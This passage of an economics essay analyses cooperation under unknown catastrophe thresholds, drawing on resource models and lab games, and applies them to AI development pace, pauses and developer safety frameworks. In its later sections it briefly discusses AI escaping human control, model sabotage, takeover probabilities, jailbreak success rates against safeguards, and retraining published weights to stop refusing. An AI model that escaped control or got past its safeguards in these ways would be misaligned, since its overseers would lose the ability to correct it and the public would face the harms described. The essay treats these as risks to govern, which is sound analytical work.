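With the loss, suppose the other nine players give 15 chips each. If the tenth holds back one chip, they save €0.95 and lose €15. Giving 15 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Everyone giving nothing is another, because no single player can reach 150 chips alone. Each player gains €12.50 in the first equilibrium and loses €4 in the second, so the group only has to coordinate on the better one.

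### Doubt about where it is, and doubt about how bad it is

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, and that the others have agreed to contribute enough to reach the top of the range. Holding back one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, so it costs the player an expected 15/w and still saves €0.95. If w is above 15/0.95, or 15.8, holding back pays, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which nobody gives anything. Barrett and Dannenberg call this width the dividing line. In general it equals

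X/(c − b),

where X is each party's loss from the catastrophe, c is the cost of the last unit of abatement and b is the party's own ordinary benefit from that unit.

The group's interest doesn't change at this line. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, the last chip costs €1 and brings €2 to the ten players in total, but only €0.20 to its owner. A wider range makes each chip less likely to be decisive, as it did for Brozović and Schlenker's lake manager. The effect on restraint is much stronger with ten players because each counts only a tenth of the loss.

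Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe has no such effect. If the loss is either €5 or €25 with equal chances, and the threshold is known to be 150, holding back one chip still triggers the entire loss, which averages €15. In a model of climate treaties between risk-neutral countries, Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) found that uncertainty about the damage left the results unchanged, while uncertainty about the threshold normally made coordination collapse, whether the distribution had thin or fat tails. Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), confirmed this difference with human players.

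### Users who already have a safe level

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, asked what happens when nobody knows the threshold but everyone knows that present use is harmless. N identical users share a resource that refills completely each period, such as a reservoir. If their total use in any period exceeds a fixed level, the resource collapses for good. The threshold therefore applies to the control, total use, rather than to a stock. The users know that a total use of s is safe. Each takes an equal share, s/N, and may take more. A user gets utility u(c) from consuming c and has a discount factor of β.

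Like the town with its aquifer, the users learn from a harmless step only that the new level is safe, so they can decide in advance where to stop. The chance of crossing the threshold is the same however many steps they take to get there, and the damage doesn't depend on how far past it they go. Since they prefer consumption now to consumption later, they should take the whole step in the first period or take none. The step is smaller if s is larger, because the users then have more to lose.

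Staying at s is an equilibrium if

(1 − β + β/N) u′(s/N) ≤ β h(s) u(s/N),

where h(s) is the risk per unit of extra use. The left side is a user's gain from taking slightly more. The user keeps all of the extra amount in the first period but only an Nth of it later, when everyone shares the new safe level. The right side is the risk multiplied by the user's own share of what a collapse would destroy.

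In Diekert's worked example, utility is the square root of consumption, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the whole resource, and β is 0.8, a low value he chose to make the effects visible with few users. His formulas give the following chances that the users destroy the resource in the first period.

| Use known to be safe, as a share of the resource | One owner | Five users | Ten users |
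|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 46% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten users stay at the safe level if it is at least 0.64 of the resource, while a single owner would stay there if it were at least 0.38. If the safe level is below 0.2, the ten users take the whole resource at once. If they take a smaller step without crossing the threshold, they stay at the new level from then on, as a single owner would.

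Diekert calls this equilibrium "cautious", although it carries an 88 per cent chance of ruin. There is always an "aggressive" equilibrium too, in which everyone grabs all they can because everyone else does. A valuable safe level makes the cautious choice robust to doubts about the others. At a safe level of 0.7, a user who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that all the others will grab still does better by taking only the usual share.

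Diekert's users can coordinate without knowing the threshold, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players usually can't. In both games, each party compares its gain from slightly less restraint with the added risk times its own loss. But Diekert's users already have a safe level and only need to avoid exceeding it, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players must contribute chips to reach one. Diekert's result therefore depends on the present level being safe, which it may not be if the harm is delayed. The threat also restrains users less when they draw down a finite stock, as in a mine that may cave in, because it limits them only until their extraction would have fallen below the safe level anyway.

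### Ten players and one decision

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the chip game with students at the University of Magdeburg, using ten groups of ten for each version of the threshold. Each student received €11 to play with and €20 to cover losses. The players first made nonbinding proposals for the group total and nonbinding pledges of their own, then contributed once. The first and last rows of the table come from the 2012 experiment.

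| Threshold (chips) | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | none |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | none |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | none |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the last three rows, one group had a 7 per cent chance and the other 29 had none. Behaviour changed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, and the dividing line in the model is 15.8 chips.

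Pledge-keeping followed the same pattern. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. With the widest range of possible thresholds, only 18 per cent did, even though the average proposal was the highest of all, at 166 chips. The students still gave much more than the zero that the theory predicts, probably because ten cheap chips cost only €1.

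### Six players and ten rounds

In a second family of experiments, six players receive €40 each and can contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group misses its target, each player loses 90 per cent of their remaining money. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared three kinds of target. The first was known to be €120, and the second was equally likely to be any of thirteen values from €0 to €240. For the third, a participant who didn't know the purpose had set the odds by spreading 52 balls over the same thirteen values as they liked, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds.

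Every group reached the target when it was known with certainty. Uncertainty about the target made contributions more erratic and success rarer, and these effects were strongest when the probabilities were unknown. Later evidence is mixed. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find that groups do better when they know the probabilities, while others find no significant effect.

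Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the first two versions in Australia and added two in which an unexpected warning narrowed the range after five rounds. They had 240 participants, with ten groups for each version.

| What the players knew about the target | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
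|---|---|---|
| $120 for certain | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Most of the drop from 90 to 42 per cent was not a failure of cooperation. A single manager maximising the group's expected money would contribute $107 and accept a 44 per cent chance of success, because each dollar spent on safety leaves less to protect. Purely selfish players would contribute about $11. The groups contributed $101, so they cooperated almost fully. The chip game is better evidence that uncertainty encourages free-riding, because in the version with the widest range the players gave 77 when the group's best total was 200.

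After the narrow warning, $22 from each player would have removed all risk, and paying it was the group's best plan. But the last dollar would have saved the player who gave it only about $0.68 on average. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would stop at $125 in total, close to the $124 that the groups gave. Only two of the ten groups reached the safe total of $132. The improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could also be due to chance, since a statistical test didn't reliably distinguish the two.

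### From students to states and firms

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that negotiators may need to know a threshold to within 10 to 30 per cent, though they add that the experiments can't settle the figure. Any such percentage is questionable because, in the model, the dividing line is proportional to each party's loss. If each player in the chip game stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to 105, and even the range from 100 to 200 would allow full cooperation. Climate Central reports that Barrett thinks uncertainty would have to fall to nearly zero, which he considers impossible. His view holds if each country's own loss is modest compared with the cost of its last cuts. Barrett also notes that if the possible loss were unlimited, every country would want to cut as much as it could, whatever the others did.

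The number and size of the parties also matter. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that avoiding a climate threshold may require cuts by only a few large emitters, such as China and the United States. A large emitter that trusts enough of the others to act may find it worthwhile to act itself. A large country also bears more of the total damage than one of ten equal players. But unequal parties have more to disagree about. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players kept to this pattern in later rounds unless they could exchange pledges.

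Nearly all these studies use students, who risk only money that the experimenters have just given them. The differences between versions of a game probably apply to governments and firms better than the amounts contributed do. A government or firm that weighs its own costs and losses has the same incentive to hold back when the range of possible thresholds is wide, but it may not share the students' willingness to give 77 chips when giving none would serve their own interests best. Governments and firms also deal with each other for decades and can inspect, reward and retaliate, which the students could not.

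### What restores cooperation

When the threshold is known, communication is often enough for groups to reach the target. Milinski and colleagues ran the ten-round game without communication, and only five of their ten groups reached the certain target of €120. All ten groups reached it in Dannenberg and colleagues' version, which allowed non-binding proposals. The penalty also differed. A group that missed the target would lose 90 per cent of its money for certain, whereas in the original it had a 90 per cent chance of losing all of it.

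A treaty can have the same effect, as Barrett shows with the numbers from Milinski's game. Suppose six countries choose their contributions once, and treaty members set theirs together before any outsider chooses. With all six in the treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five can cut their total to €84. The outsider then expects to keep €4 whether it pays the missing €36 or accepts the risk of catastrophe, so it pays. The members keep €23.20 each, while the outsider keeps €4 instead of €20, so no country gains by leaving. The treaty works because everyone knows exactly how much is missing, which is impossible when the threshold is uncertain.

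Beyond the dividing line, the parties have to impose the penalty themselves. In the chip game with the widest range, a player gains €0.80 on balance by holding back an expensive chip, so a fine above €0.80 per missing chip would make full contribution an equilibrium again. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and restricts trade between members and non-members. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions. Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups also coped better with uncertainty when players committed early and credibly, which fits other evidence that many people give if they expect others to.

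In Diekert's model, users could agree on the step a single owner would take and threaten to deplete the resource if anyone took more. The threat may not be credible, because if a breach did no harm, all the users would be better off sharing what was left. Diekert raises this problem and thinks a contract binding the users for just two periods would probably be enough to solve it. He also describes a hazard-rate model by Miller and Nkuiya in which a hazard that users can influence leads to larger coalitions, and in some cases to full cooperation.

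## Dangerous AI capability levels read as an unknown threshold

Many researchers think that AI systems above some level of ability could cause a catastrophe, either because people use them for mass harm, such as making a biological weapon, or because the systems escape human control. The companies and governments that develop advanced AI may share this danger, and none of them knows where that level is. They decide how fast to approach it, much as a town decides how far to draw down its aquifer.

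### The mapping

| | Aquifer | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | groundwater | capability of the most advanced systems |
| Control | pumping | pace of training and deployment |
| Threshold | level at which salt water enters | capability at which catastrophic harm becomes possible |
| Event | salt water intrusion | loss of control or mass misuse |
| Record that matters | lowest stock so far | highest capability so far |
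| No-catastrophe benchmark | pumping with no threat | development at full speed |

Low capability is on the safe side of the threshold, as low pollution is for a lake. But pollution decays and an aquifer refills, while a trained model stays equally capable, so a developer can hold capability constant by training nothing stronger. Precaution can mean stopping at a lower capability than the benchmark, if measured by stock, or advancing more slowly at the same capability, if measured by control.

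The post-event value depends on which event happens. A permanent loss of control might leave people with nothing to manage, like the total collapse of a fishery. An attack with an AI-designed weapon could kill many people but still leave society able to use AI afterwards, so its effect is closer to a large one-off penalty.

### What each formulation would recommend

The unknown-threshold formulation suits AI if the dangerous capability level is fixed, if people notice at once when it is crossed, and if systems below it are harmless however long people use them. Weapons design partly supports the last condition, since a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't supply it however often people ask. Danger might also arise abruptly. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies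 "might change suddenly with scale".

Under these assumptions, there is an equilibrium interval, as there is for the aquifer, within which developers should stop at the capability they have already reached. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly recommends a global halt before AI reaches dangerous levels. The halt might last decades, until researchers can make powerful systems safe.

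The hazard-rate formulation fits if the danger recurs with use. Each day a capable model runs, criminals have another chance to get past its safeguards, and the model has another chance to act against its developers. Stopping at the present level leaves a risk that lasts as long as the model is in use, so the manager has to lower the hazard through better safeguards or by withdrawing models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed random chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and so has an interest in the view that careful developers should continue, but the misuse example also suggests that the hazard depends on safeguards.

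If nobody could change the hazard, developers would have the same reason to hurry as a fishery owner facing a constant hazard of total collapse. A company is in that position if it expects a reckless rival to cause the catastrophe whatever the company does.

### A model with both kinds of danger

The paper closest to the resource models is by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, who cites Cropper, Clarke and Reed, Tsur and Zemel, and Polasky and colleagues as forerunners. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Let A be capability, which runs from 0, when AI can automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Let Z be the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate is

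λ = [h(A) + k(A) × dA/dt] × e^(−Z).

The term h(A) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability A in use. The term with k(A) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

Gan treats both terms as hazards, but the step hazard has the same form as the risk that Tsur and Zemel's town faces. Each is a risk per unit of movement multiplied by the speed of movement. The step hazard is zero when capability isn't changing, and its total over a given increase in capability doesn't depend on how fast the laboratory makes that increase. The model therefore contains both formulations, with the step hazard representing an unknown threshold. Safety research can lower the step hazard, however, whereas the town can't change the rock by learning more.

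Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and presents them as illustrations. At full speed, capability rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. State and step hazard contribute equally, so either alone would give a 50 per cent chance. Gan notes that others put the danger much lower. One forecasting group gives a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

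Suppose only the step hazard exists. In the scenario, advancing by one hundredth of the capability range carries a 0.19 per cent risk of catastrophe at the start and a 1.7 per cent risk at the end. If each hundredth raises the value of staying put by 1 per cent, then under the town's rule developers should stop about three quarters of the way up. By then they would have run a 31 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they would face no further risk after stopping.

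Stopping there is very dangerous when the state hazard is included. The table applies Gan's formulas to a laboratory that stops for one year at different levels.

| Capability at which the laboratory stops | Month reached at full speed | Risk in that year, step hazard only | With state hazard and the usual safety research | With state hazard and no new safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
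| 0.35 | 13 | 0 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 17 | 0 | 75% | 89% |

Pausing early is still worthwhile, because safety knowledge reduces the hazard from every later model. A month of the usual safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. At the start, a one-month pause adds 0.002 to the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) and removes 0.115, about fifty times as much. As capability rises, a pause adds more hazard and removes less. By about month 16, a pause with only the usual safety research adds more hazard than it removes.

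Slowing down also helps only if people learn more in the meantime. If the laboratory took twice as long at every level and gained no extra knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent, because each model would be in use for longer. If research continues as usual, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

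Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling while also limiting delay so that a rival can't take the lead, whereas the resource economists look for the best policy. In the scenario, the ceiling is 4.9 per cent a month for the whole industry and the limit on delay is twelve months.

Without any safety research, the most capable model would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research. The halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 (18 months at full speed plus the year of delay). If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and finish within 30 months.

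Gan also gives a policy that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Since its computing power quadruples in that year, it can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest keep working on safety. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The policy is precautionary by control but not by stock, because the laboratory still ends at the same capability.

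The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured. Gan also reports that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) avoid a related problem by looking for the best guarantee across all the ways society might learn about a technology's dangers. They find that an adaptive speed limit provides this guarantee, a result similar in spirit to the maxmin rule.

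### Stopping when a rival may not

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same hazards to two countries that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

Computers keep getting more plentiful during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster than at the start. After a 24-month pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring, and in the example monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The AI Futures Project's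 own plan has a pause of five years. Unlike the town with the aquifer, which can hold its stock forever with no extra trouble, these countries find the pause harder to maintain every month.

If the follower doesn't pause, caution by the leader can backfire. In Gan's scenario, capping the leader's monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because the follower catches up when both are highly capable.

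*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Here the catastrophe is closer to a one-time gamble than to a hazard or a threshold in capability. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it less bad, both may race, even if they agree that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. In between, the leading state may pause while the other races to close the gap. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line similarly moves with the size of each party's loss.

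### Growth, learning and the pace of adoption

Other economists weigh the danger of AI against the wealth it could bring. Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma*, examines the best timing for the use of AI when it may threaten human existence, as Gans (2024) describes it. A simple version of the trade-off, with round numbers chosen for illustration, shows what it depends on. Suppose that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending everything, and that the danger stops when society stops using AI. Counting only life after the stop, society should stop when

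u(c)/[u′(c)c] = 0.10/0.01 = 10,

where u(c) is the utility of consumption c. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose it is 6 today. If utility is logarithmic, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, it should stop after 4.5 years, 57 per cent richer, having taken a 4.4 per cent risk. The danger in this version is a hazard rate that lasts only while society uses AI. People who agree entirely about the hazard could therefore differ by decades on when to stop, because they value extra wealth differently.

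Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that may or may not be dangerous, and society learns which over time. Their danger is a hazard rate of uncertain size, like that of the town that doesn't know its hazard. In each sector of the economy, society chooses between the old technology and the new one. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, derive a cut-off L:

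L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)].

A sector should use the new technology if the yearly damage after a disaster, relative to the technology's productivity, would be below L. The expression for L compares the extra output before a disaster with the loss after it. The new technology's output advantage is α, and its productivity lead, in logarithms, is q. The discount rate is ρ, and the new and old technologies grow at rates g_N and g_O. In the product μλη, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back afterwards.

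With α = 1, an old technology half as productive, a discount rate of 5 per cent, growth rates of 2 and 1 per cent, and μλη at 1 per cent a year, L is 2.1. If quiet years halve μ, L rises to 3.6 and more sectors should adopt. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that optimal adoption is gradual and usually speeds up. If the new technology instead grows at 4 per cent rather than 2, with μ unchanged, L falls from 2.1 to 1.4 because the damage grows with the technology. When damages are large and proportional to productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption, a case of precaution by control.

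Gans's published paper, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), reverses the advice by assuming a different way of learning. If society discovers harms only by using AI, it learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the knowledge sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. The risk here is a harm of unknown size that appears in use and can be repaired or reversed to some extent, as in Groeneveld and colleagues' experiments with a pollutant. Gans's argument is weak if the harm is a permanent loss of control, because people would learn about it too late to use the knowledge.

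None of these models applies the resource results directly. Gan's model has the most similar form of hazard, but it takes the ceiling and the deadline as given. None of them gives developers a prior over a fixed dangerous capability level and solves for the level at which to stop.

### Capability thresholds as developers write them

AI developers use "threshold" differently. In their safety frameworks, it means a capability level, described in advance, at which the developer should have stronger safeguards. Development can continue past that level. Nobody knows exactly how it relates to the level at which catastrophe becomes possible, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached even the described level.

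Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, lists four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical and biological weapons | replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
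| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

For the last threshold, a speed-up is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects the rate of progress to double, and the doubling is plausibly caused by automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

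The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, monitoring of all its critical AI development work, and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that a catastrophe won't come from users, thieves, employees or the models themselves, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if others don't.

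The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. The first version of the policy went further, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's reason for the change is the free-rider problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer stops.

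OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels to track models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's summary, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The Decoder reports that High models need safeguards before release and Critical models also need them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework doesn't yet specify the safeguards for Critical models.

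Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Some smaller developers have promised more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to halt development if its tests for dangerous capabilities aren't ready when its models pass certain benchmark scores. The evaluation gives that developer's policy on pausing only 25 per cent, partly because the policy sets no explicit level of danger at which development would stop.

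### When a level cannot be ruled out

Developers have begun to take precautions even without proof that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model hadn't crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It then cited this uncertainty in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

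Anthropic's definition also allows a threshold to be met in advance. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met because of what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model hadn't met it. METR, an outside evaluator, had already questioned Anthropic's earlier assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

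Anthropic has since used the pace of development as its control. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, though no incident had prompted it. If the danger were a fixed threshold, a six-week delay would only postpone crossing it. In Gan's scenario, six more weeks of the usual safety research would remove about 11 per cent of all later hazard.

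## Where the mapping to AI fails

The advice for managing aquifers and fisheries depends on assumptions about the stock, the threshold and the manager. Seven of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. Some can be corrected with a small change to the model, but others require changing the advice.

### No single stock to measure

An AI developer has no single measure of capability comparable to the water level in a town's well, because a model can be strong in one field and weaker in another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, succeeded in 53.5 and 50.5 per cent of attempts respectively in one of the company's hacking tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Yet OpenAI found that only Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Broad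 measures can also become unreliable. METR tracks the length of task that models can complete, counted in a skilled person's working time, and says that its set of tasks no longer measures the strongest models reliably.

A threshold model can handle several stocks if they can be added together. Nævdal's climate planner can add two greenhouse gases because both trap heat, but nobody has a common unit for skill at hacking and skill at biology. If a new AI model is better at one and worse at the other, its developer can't say whether its overall capability is higher than that of any earlier model.

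*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common gauge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and its logarithm falls as models improve, much as the water level falls when a town pumps. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's readings as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could usefully reason in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This comes close to describing AI as a stock with thresholds at unknown levels, though with a separate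 threshold for each ability.

Pachocki concedes that the gauge doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the proposal but objects that the score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though models became far more useful over that period.

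A lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose each question has two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it always picks correctly, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. It picks wrongly a tenth of the time, but its log-perplexity is only 0.14.

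### Large steps with late results

The town can stop pumping at exactly the level it planned, whereas a developer can choose the size of a training run but not what the resulting model will be able to do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn this only after they have built the model. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76 and began to get answers to long-standing questions, one after another.

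Stopping is more attractive when the number of steps a training run will take is unpredictable. In the earlier example with a uniform prior over ten steps, staying put was worth 100 and each step added 15. A run that reliably delivers three steps has an expected value of 101.5, so it is worth doing. A run that is equally likely to deliver one step or five also averages three, but its expected value is only 95.5. Taking five steps instead of three lowers the expected value by 14, while taking one instead of three raises it by only 2.

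Developers can make the steps smaller by testing during training. OpenAI ran smaller-scale training and evaluations before its largest planned run in August, and it now gives some outside assessors access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A developer that overshoots can also withhold the new model. That works if the danger begins when the public gets access, but not if the model can do serious harm during training, because withholding it would then come too late.

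### Old levels can become dangerous

If a threshold is fixed, water levels that were safe in the past remain safe, but a level of AI capability can become dangerous later, because people keep finding new things to do with a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 29 September it added to the model's safety report a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers a question and stops. In November, OpenAI introduced a model for security research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

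Wider use adds risk even without new tools, because more users will find more gaps in a model's safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance depends on OpenAI's other defences, which include automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

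These defences work only while the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

Use can also make a fixed level safer, because developers see how people misuse a model and close the gaps. They can also withdraw a model that they run themselves. A year without serious incidents is therefore some evidence of safety, but only for that year's tools, users and safeguards. If the definition of the stock included all of these, and the past maximum of the combination were treated as safe, almost every commercially useful change would exceed that maximum.

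### Knowledge does not drain away

Rain refills an overused aquifer, but nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build a model once it has spread. If a developer deletes its own copy of the model, other people still know the methods they learned from it.

The world can't lower its AI capability the way a town can let its stock refill. This difference matters little under the unknown-threshold formulation, because the town's best plan never relies on recovery. It matters much more under the hazard-rate formulation, where a town whose stock is too low should let it refill. If the world's AI capability is already too high, the only remaining ways to reduce the hazard are better safeguards and limits on who can use the models.

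Cropper's mineral deposit may seem a better comparison than the aquifer because it never refills, but both models overstate, in one respect, what a society gives up by halting. A society that stops mining gets nothing more from the deposit, while one that stops training stronger models can go on using those it has.

A model can also become less dangerous without losing any knowledge. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data-compression program while testing its own defences. The program has since had corrected releases, so a model that could exploit the old version is now slightly less dangerous. Software can recover this way within weeks as corrections spread, but recovery is likely to be much slower for biological weapons, since new vaccines take longer to make and distribute.

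### A threshold that moves

In the aquifer model, geology determines the threshold. For AI, the capability level at which catastrophe becomes possible depends on safeguards and on how well potential victims defend themselves, and both can change while capability stays the same.

The table gives the chance of crossing the dangerous level within a year, assuming that level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten steps of capability.

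| Yearly change in the threshold | Developer takes three steps | Developer stands still |
|---|---|---|
| rises by one step | 20% | 0 |
| stays where it is | 30% | 0 |
| falls by one step | 40% | 10% |

If better safeguards raise the threshold by one step a year, a one-year pause makes the next step safe. This is the best argument for pausing, and it has no counterpart in the basic aquifer model. If the threshold is falling, however, pausing isn't safe.

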